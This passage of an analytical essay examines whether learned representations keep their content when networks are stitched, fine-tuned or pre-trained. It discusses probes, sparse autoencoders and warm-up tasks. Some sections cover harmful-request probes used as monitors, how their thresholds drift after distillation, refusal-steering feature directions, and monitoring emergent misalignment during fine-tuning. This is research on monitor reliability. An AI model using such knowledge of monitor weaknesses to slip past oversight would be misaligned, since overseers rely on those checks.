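| Translated activations, added at low strength | 9.3 |
| A blend with 30% translated activations | 4.9 |
| Translated activations as replacements | 0.3 |
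| The same, rescaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.8 |
| Translated activations from the wrong questions | 0.6 |
| Random vectors of the receiver's usual length | 0.0 |

Replacing the receiver's activations with translated ones destroyed almost all of its ability. The translated activations were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length recovered only half a point. Putting the receiver's own activations back through the insertion code changed nothing, so the code wasn't at fault. Activations from the right questions failed just as badly as those from the wrong questions, so the failure of the wrong ones isn't evidence for Zhang and Xin's claim that the match between question and activation matters.

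The small gain from adding activations at low strength could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +1.3 points. But this intervention barely changed the receiver's activations, so it could hardly have helped. The receiver had also read the whole question, and the sender was the smaller model, so even a perfect transfer might have added nothing. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, task and type of map, and note that the receiver was very weak at the task to begin with.

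The experiments differ in how much of the map has to be accurate. Carrying a single direction requires only that Md be accurate, and errors in other directions don't matter. Replacement, however, inserts S(a) with all its errors. A cosine similarity of 0.97 allows an error perpendicular to the correct activation and about a quarter of its length, and the later layers may be sensitive to that error.

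Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that replacement is risky. When they joined Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, the next-token loss was 3.99, compared with 3.14 for the larger model alone and 3.60 for the smaller one. The joined model can still predict text to some extent, but similar damage could well reduce a score of 9% on hard questions to almost nothing. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, because a map that is too inaccurate to preserve one particular step of reasoning can still preserve a content as general as "German".

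### Fine-tuned networks

After fine-tuning, one can apply the original model's probes and vectors directly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by fine-tuning on text that a stronger model wrote. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

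Meanwhile, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. Under distillation, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts. If the two classes were round clouds of points, a probe would keep cos θ of their separation after a turn of θ, or 87% for 30°. The probes kept 88% to 98% in the distilled models, probably because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their output. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

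It's less clear which content survived. Tsatsos trained the probes on prompts where harmless requests also contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". On these prompts, the probes clearly beat a classifier given only the text, which reached 0.73. On a second set, their advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes may therefore be partly detecting whether a prompt sounds harmful. Tsatsos ran no interventions, so the results don't show whether the models use this information.

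In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) provide both kinds of evidence for SAEs. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models, where reconstruction was only 7% to 9% worse. They also compared which features were active on the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations had clearly diverged. On those tokens, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per token in each model, the two shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

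Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active, and seldom creates new ones. They tested this on refusals in Gemma-2-2B. Features that responded to harmful requests in the chat model could be combined into a direction that controlled its refusals. Features chosen by their responses in the base model had much less effect, and the two groups of 64 features had only five in common. A label such as "responds to harmful requests" may therefore fit a feature in one model but not in the other. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, however, which were in chat format for the chat model and in a plainer format for the base model.

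*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar contrast in a small Gemma 3 model. After fine-tuning on a test of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original ones, but the similarity between the SAE's feature activations had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the feature similarity was 0.874.

Neither number measures content very well. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the raw similarity. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998 even though their second coordinates are opposite. The SAE can instead exaggerate a small change in the activation, because it sets a feature to zero when the feature's input is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a drop in the input from 0.51 to 0.49 switches the feature off completely.

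*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on their own output. Its results suggest that poor reconstruction does not necessarily mean lost content. In a Gemma model, the SAE's reconstructions drifted strongly, especially in deeper layers, but tests of individual features did not show damage as strong or as consistent. Retraining the SAE restored much of the lost probing performance at the middle layer. In a Pythia model, some of the loss remained even after retraining.

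Fine-tuning can also rearrange contents relative to one another. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) finds that when a model learned new facts, its activations for entities left out of the training data did not all shift together, so the distances between them changed. If distances are the vehicle of content, that is a change in content, and no single correction applied to every activation would undo it. Self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs, reduced the change.

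### Relying on an old probe

Someone who built a probe before the network was changed should first test it on labelled examples in the new network. A few hundred may be enough, since Tsatsos trained his probes on 450 prompts. It also helps to know how well the probe generalised in the original network. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured this for probes meant to measure a model's beliefs before applying them to fine-tuned versions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out data in two models.

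The threshold needs checking too. If fine-tuning adds the same amount to every score, the AUROC doesn't change, because the inputs stay in the same order, but many more of them may cross the threshold. Tsatsos's probes flagged harmless prompts that sounded harmful 29–42% of the time in the base models and 38–68% of the time in the distilled models. A monitor that blocked flagged prompts would have blocked noticeably more harmless ones after distillation, even though the AUROC on those prompts fell by at most 0.015.

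Researchers can also use an old direction only to measure change, without assuming that it kept its meaning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes directions and SAE features from the base model and reads them at every stage of fine-tuning. It then trains a separate predictor to relate their drift to misaligned behaviour. Training the predictor requires measurements of that behaviour at many stages, and the paper uses 100 to 160 per model.

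If the probe is supposed to track something that the network acts on, one should also repeat the intervention. The results can come apart:

| Old probe still separates the inputs | Old direction still has the predicted effect | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The content survived, as far as these inputs can show |
| Yes | No | The information is there, but the later layers don't use it in the same way |
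| No | Yes | The direction still affects behaviour, but different inputs activate it |
| No | No | The content is gone, or it has moved to another direction |

When both tests fail, training a new probe on the same layer can help distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there, and one can repeat the intervention with the new probe's direction. If the new probe fails, the information may have been lost, or it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

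## Which explanation of pre-training the evidence supports

A content can survive a move and still have nothing to do with why the new network works. One can even argue that surviving content is never the reason, if vehicles depend on the later layers:

1. What the later layers currently do with an early layer's activations determines which vehicles that layer has.
2. Pre-training for a new task replaces the later layers with ones that do something else.
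3. So the old vehicles don't carry over to the new network.
4. Anything that doesn't carry over can't explain why the new network does well.
5. So the old vehicles and their contents don't explain the success of pre-training.

The argument looks sound for decision regions, because their boundaries come from T and disappear with it, but its first premise is false for distances between points. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, says we should be explicit about which type of entity bears content, and whether the first premise is true here depends on that choice.

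Two other steps are weaker than they look. Replacing the later layers removes the old regions only if the new layers draw different boundaries. And something can help explain a result after it is gone, as the wooden frame used to build a stone arch does after builders remove it. The old T similarly shaped H, because pre-training adjusted H's weights to suit it. This explains where the weights came from, but not what in H's output helps the new layers.

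There are at least five candidates for what does:

| What explains the success | How its defenders answer the argument |
|---|---|
| The arrangement of points | Later layers don't determine the vehicles |
| Information that a new reader could use | The old vehicles are gone, but something useful remains |
| Regions like the old ones, which training draws again | The new layers do much the same as the old ones |
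| Content that H acquired during pre-training | Past use determines content, so removing T doesn't change it |
| Properties of the weights that have no content | The old vehicles are gone, and the new network doesn't need them |

### The arrangement of points

Frozen layers keep every cluster and every distance between the old inputs, so someone who takes these to be the vehicles of content can say that the content stayed. But the new layers may not use this arrangement. Shea's *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure* gives the honeybee dance as an example of unused structure. The dance has more waggles the farther away the nectar is, so similar dances stand for similar distances. But no bee compares two dances, so the similarity between them represents nothing.

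Shea calls a family of representations like the bee's "organized", and argues that organization can be useful even when it carries no content of its own. If the firing rates of two neurons stand for two quantities, a third neuron can add the quantities by adding the rates. The mycologist may benefit from organization in a similar way. If H puts photographs of fly agarics close together, an output layer that learns to classify a few of them will usually classify their neighbours correctly too. The arrangement would then explain part of the head start, whether or not the distances represent anything.

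Encoders with a better arrangement might then transfer better, but nobody knows in advance which arrangement is better. One guess is the arrangement that successful encoders share. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (Radwan, 2026) compared image encoders that had learned from labels, altered copies of images, captions or filling in hidden parts of images. Twelve of them arranged the same photographs very similarly, with an average CKA of 0.865 after a correction for chance. The score for two encoders that had learned to fill in hidden parts was 0.116.

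However, similarity to the shared arrangement did not predict transfer. Across eleven encoders and four new tasks, its rank correlation with the accuracy of a linear classifier was −0.08. Eleven encoders are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is no sign of one here. In another experiment, Radwan trained a network from scratch. Its similarity to the shared arrangement rose to 0.58 in the first 5 of 50 epochs and then stopped rising, while its accuracy kept rising, from 46% at that point to 76%.

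Radwan nevertheless claims that a related score selects encoders for new tasks better than LogME, a standard method that needs labels. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of −0.08. The benchmark for that claim comes from a paper whose title includes "static rank-based baselines beat LogME", so beating LogME on it may not mean much. The preprint has other problems, such as a claim that six pairs of image types all scored above 0.50 when its table lists 0.43 for one of them. Its evidence counts against explaining transfer by similarity to other networks, but does little to show whether a particular encoder's arrangement suits a particular task.

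### Information that a new reader could use

Another possible explanation is that a disposition carried over, even though the old vehicles are gone. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and its solubility explains why it dissolves in water. Similarly, H(x) may be easy to read for the new task before anything exists to read it.

Xu and colleagues introduced a measure of this in 2020, usable information. One first chooses a set V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that X has about Y is then

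I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any reader in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. All four pairs are equally common, and the task is to tell whether the numbers differ. The pair determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a linear classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the input, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose H computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Equal pairs go to (0, 0), and the others go to (1, 0) or (0, 1). A line can separate these, so a linear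 classifier can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the usable information is 1 bit.

Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase between the pixels and H(x), so it could explain the mycologist's success.

The definition has a gap, though. It concerns the best reader in V, and finding that reader may take far more than two thousand photographs. Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations*, show how much this matters. They took a network trained on ImageNet and either froze it and trained only a new last layer, or fine-tuned all of it. The last column gives the total distance that the weights moved during fine-tuning, divided by the square root of the number of training examples:

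| New dataset | Test error, frozen (%) | Test error, fine-tuned (%) | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 1.22 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.2 | 14.0 | 3.70 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 35.1 | 21.0 | 2.38 |

With the network frozen, the error on the training images never exceeded 0.15%. A linear layer could therefore separate almost all the birds it had seen by species, but it misclassified about a third of new bird photographs. For common objects, which are closer to ImageNet's own classes, the error on new photographs was only 6%. For a related task, the old layers provide features that let a linear layer generalise to new images.

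The low training errors also help us judge whether a potential vehicle is already a vehicle. If a layer has at least as many units as there are images, a linear reader can usually give those images any labels, including random ones. If every possible reading counted as a vehicle, the layer would represent every arbitrary way of sorting the images. Requiring the reading to work on new images too rules out most of these. Even then, no reader in the network acts on where a photograph lands, so a misplaced photograph has no effect there. That makes it hard to see how the layer could misrepresent the photograph, and Harding and many others expect a representation to be capable of error. The noise clusters in the stitching experiments are another reason for caution, since a receiver could read them easily although they represented nothing.

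So a potential vehicle is probably not an actual vehicle. This doesn't weaken the explanation, because a disposition can explain the head start whether or not philosophers call it content.

An older kind of pre-training fits this account well. Before it was practical to train deep networks all at once, researchers often trained them one layer at a time without labels, and added an output layer for the task at the end. Thomas, Lindenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding*, cite work on this by Erhan and colleagues (2010) among the evidence that pre-trained networks learn faster and become more accurate. At the time of pre-training, the layers that would later use the activations for the task did not exist. There were no old task vehicles to lose, and pre-training helped anyway. (The layers weren't entirely without readers, since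 a common method trained each one together with a temporary decoder that rebuilt its input. But that decoder's job was not the task that the layers eventually served.)

### Regions that training draws again

If the new task is close to the old one, the new layers may do nearly the same thing as the old ones. Suppose the mycologist moves a classifier of British mushrooms to French ones, many of which are the same species. Many of the new output layer's boundaries would probably be close to the old ones, in which case the vehicles would have formed again instead of moving.

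One can test this by giving the old and new networks the same photographs and measuring the mutual information between their answers. A high value means the two networks divide the photographs in similar ways. But similar regions don't always return. Yosinski and colleagues' networks sometimes lost accuracy when their later layers were replaced with new ones trained on the original task.

Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that fine-tuning mostly keeps the old organisation. After fine-tuning on different datasets, their networks' weights were still close to the pre-trained weights and to one another, while networks that started from random weights ended up far away, even on the same dataset. But the boundary that gradually turned from colour to shape showed that nearby weights can still produce different regions. Liu and colleagues also describe the distance moved as roughly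 proportional to the test error, but the table supports this only loosely. The weights moved farther for cars than for birds, although the error for cars was lower.

Thomas and colleagues' own experiment shows how far a network may have to change even for a fairly similar task. They trained two networks to tell from brain scans which of 16 mental states a person was in. The scans came from six experimental tasks. Then they moved the networks to a seventh task, in which people looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools. These are the accuracies in per cent on scans of people who were not in the training data:

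| Weights | 2D network | 3D network |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, frozen except for the output layer | 54.7 | 64.5 |
| Random at the start, all trained | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Pre-trained, all fine-tuned | 82.1 | 83.5 |

Thomas and colleagues examined the networks' hidden layers and concluded that the benefit came from reusing learned features. The accuracies don't fit this well if "reusing" means using the features unchanged. The frozen networks scored 26 and 18 points lower than networks with no pre-training, although a more flexible output layer might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch by only a little over 1 point. It seems more likely that the old features were a good starting point that training had to change a good deal.

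Even when the old regions do return, we still have to explain why they return more easily than they would from random weights. The reason must lie in the points that H produces or in the weights themselves. Re-formed regions are therefore more a result for the other explanations to account for than a separate explanation.

### Content from the layers' history

Teleosemantics is the view that content depends on what something was selected to do. Pumping is still the function of a heart that has stopped, because that is what hearts were selected for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representations, arguing that a state represents, roughly, whatever had to be true for the systems that used it to perform their function. The frog's state represents food because its ancestors survived by snapping at food, not at bees.

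For a neural network, training can take the place of natural selection. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, holds that the representations are distributed patterns of activation in each layer, and that this is the right level because it connects with the tasks the network was trained to perform. On a history-based account, the argument's opening premise is false because of the word "currently". The old T gave the vehicles their content during pre-training, and removing T doesn't change that history. The content would be there before the new output layer has learned anything, which is when the usual explanation of pre-training requires it.

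The mycologist's unit for round red surfaces with spots is a good test because the new network uses it for a different purpose. Suppose the unit's history with the old output layer gives it the content "ladybird". It then keeps that content in the new network, so it misrepresents every fly agaric that activates it, and the network gets the right answer because of that mistake. The content has survived, but it doesn't help explain the network's success.

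A defender might reply that the unit itself only ever represented "red with spots", and that the old network presumably recognised ladybirds by combining it with other units, such as one for legs. The "red with spots" content survives and explains the success. But this reply works only if the old layers did combine the units that way. If the unit alone determined the answer, and nearly everything red and spotted in the training images was a ladybird, the unit's history gives no reason to prefer either "ladybird" or "red with spots" as its content.

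It is also unclear when a new history replaces the old one. Training on mushrooms selects output weights that make good use of the unit, so the reader soon has its own history, even if H is frozen. The unit may then have two contents, or it may lose the old content at some point during training. Fine-tuning gives H's weights a new history too.

Liu and colleagues also found that as pre-training went on, accuracy on the old task kept rising, but the benefit for new tasks rose at first and then fell significantly. If the old contents were what helped, as this view holds, we would expect more selection for the old task to make them more useful, or at least no less so. The fall is easier to explain if the layers became too specialised for new readers to use.

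### Benefits without shared content

The argument also assumes that if vehicles don't explain the success, something has gone wrong. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea rejects a similar assumption in the debate about how people acquire concepts. Jerry Fodor held that people can acquire a new concept only by testing hypotheses built from concepts they already have. Shea uses neural networks to argue that a new representation can develop in a way that can't be explained by content. If that is right, old weights could help a network develop new features without any old content contributing.

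Pre-trained weights make training easier. Liu and colleagues found that a training step from random weights can change the loss drastically, while a step from pre-trained weights changes it only mildly. The pre-trained networks also ended in flatter minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Such minima often go with better accuracy on new data. Liu and colleagues reproduce a result by He and colleagues (2018) in which object detectors learned much faster from pre-trained weights. They also cite that work for cases where pre-training did not improve the final accuracy or even reduced it, so faster training does not guarantee a better result.

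But smoother training may itself result from having useful features. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues pre-trained three small networks, each on a different dataset with the same number of images and classes, and then fine-tuned each on 600 photographs of house numbers. Pre-training on handwritten digits helped a lot, upside-down digits helped slightly less, and pictures of clothing barely helped. Any benefit from merely having trained on images before should have been similar for all three networks, so most of the gain here depended on what the images showed.

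The opposite approach is to pre-train on data that doesn't describe the world. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained language models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list of symbols or removing duplicates from it, before training them on ordinary data. The models then needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss, 67% of the usual program code, and 86% of the usual written mathematics problems. The warm-up for the web text used 2.1 million tokens, about 0.3% as many as the text itself. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data from grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They report up to 6% better language modelling in models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data helped more than one on 1.6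 billion tokens of good natural text.

Before training on text, Jiang and colleagues replaced the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol in the model's input, with random ones. The new inputs therefore arrived at different points in the activation space, so the clusters and regions that had formed for the old symbols are very unlikely to explain the benefit of pre-training.

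In Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, the new task was even more remote. They warmed up vision transformers on sequences of nested brackets, threw away the embeddings for the brackets, and trained the models on images. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. With a smaller model, they tried several variations on CIFAR-100:

| Warm-up before training on images | Accuracy (%) |
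|---|---|
| None | 68.5 |
| Nested brackets, all 12 layers kept | 72.0 |
| Nested brackets, only the first four layers kept | 68.9 |
| Nested brackets, only the middle four kept | 70.2 |
| Nested brackets, only the last four kept | 71.7 |
| Nested brackets, weights shuffled within each layer | 69.5 |
| The same brackets in random order | 67.2 |
| Computer-generated fractal images | 64.6 |

The last four layers gave about nine-tenths of the gain and the first four about one-tenth. One would expect the reverse if pre-training worked by providing early layers that detect edges and colours. Shuffling the weights, which kept their sizes but destroyed their structure, removed about 70% of the gain, so the scale of the weights accounts for some of the benefit here but not most of it. With GPT-2's frozen layers, however, Lu and colleagues found that matching the scale recovered most of the benefit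 on two of their tasks. How much scale contributes evidently depends on the task and on whether the weights can change.

A history-based account explains little in such a case. Training selected these layers for closing brackets, so on that account they would presumably still represent brackets while sorting photographs of dogs, and that would not explain why the network sorts the photographs successfully.

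Better-behaved weights don't fully explain the benefit either, because it also depends on the warm-up task. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, compared two tasks that use the same input sequences. In both, the model reads instructions to add symbols to a memory or remove them, and then has to list what is left. Each removal takes away the newest symbol in the stack task and the oldest in the queue task. After later training on text, models warmed up on either task predicted text about equally well, but only the stack warm-up helped them answer questions that require several facts. On one set of such questions, it raised the score by up to 3.9 points out of 100, while the queue warm-up left models worse than no warm-up.

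The improvement appeared in questions where each step depends on the answer to the one before, but there was no consistent gain in questions that compare or combine separate facts. These weights seem to carry over an operation, or something that helps the model learn one. On accounts that allow operations to be vehicles, such as the one based on causal abstraction, this could count as a surviving vehicle, though an unusual one, because it has lost everything it used to operate on.

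The timing suggests that the warm-up works by influencing what the model learns afterwards. When Shinnick and colleagues moved the stack task to the end of training on text, the average gain on the questions disappeared. If the task simply added a skill, it should have helped there too, unless it also damaged what the model had learned from text, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

Jiang and colleagues traced some of these benefits to particular parts of small models. They combined the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates with the feedforward layers of one that had learned to predict a cellular automaton. After further training, the combined model averaged 89.3% on four algorithmic tasks, compared with 57.4% for a model without the earlier training. They also found that keeping part of a model could work better than keeping all of it. Keeping only the attention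 layers of the model that removed duplicates gave 80.6%, while keeping all its weights gave 52.6%.

Subject matter is still important. On CIFAR-100, the bracket warm-up added 3.5 points to a model trained from random weights. A model first trained on ImageNet reached 87.5%, 19 points above the model without any warm-up, and training on brackets before ImageNet added another 1.7 points. The ImageNet model was larger, which explains part of the 19 points, but training on real photographs very probably contributed several times as much as the brackets did. The gains in language models also come from fairly small models, with at most 3 billion parameters.

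### Which explanation fits which move

When the new task is related to the old one and the early layers are frozen, usable information best explains the benefit of pre-training. H's weights don't train, so the benefit can't come from giving them a better starting point. It has to come from the points H produces, and Liu and colleagues' results for common objects show that a single linear layer can make good use of them. The arrangement of the points is part of the same explanation, since it affects how many examples the new layer needs. If the labels overlap, regions like the old ones may form again, but finding out would require comparing the two networks' answers.

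When the layers are frozen and the new task is distant from the old one, the old points are less readable, as the errors on birds and brain scans show, and the network may do worse than one trained from scratch. If a frozen network still does well on data unlike anything it has seen, the reason is more likely its operations or the scale of its weights than its old contents. Comparing it with a network of frozen random weights of the same scale, as Lu and colleagues did, can help distinguish these explanations.

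The explanations are hardest to separate in full fine-tuning, because H's weights provide both useful features and a better starting point for learning others. On a small, related dataset the features probably matter most, since pre-training on digits helped with house numbers and pre-training on clothing didn't. With plenty of data, a network trained from scratch can come close, as it did with the brain scans, and the main benefit of pre-training may be speed. To find out how much the old subject matter contributed, an engineer can repeat the pre-training on an equally large dataset about something else. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within each layer before fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it only separates the effect of the weights' scale from the effect of their structure. The bracket experiments show that useful structure doesn't have to come from data with any relevant content.
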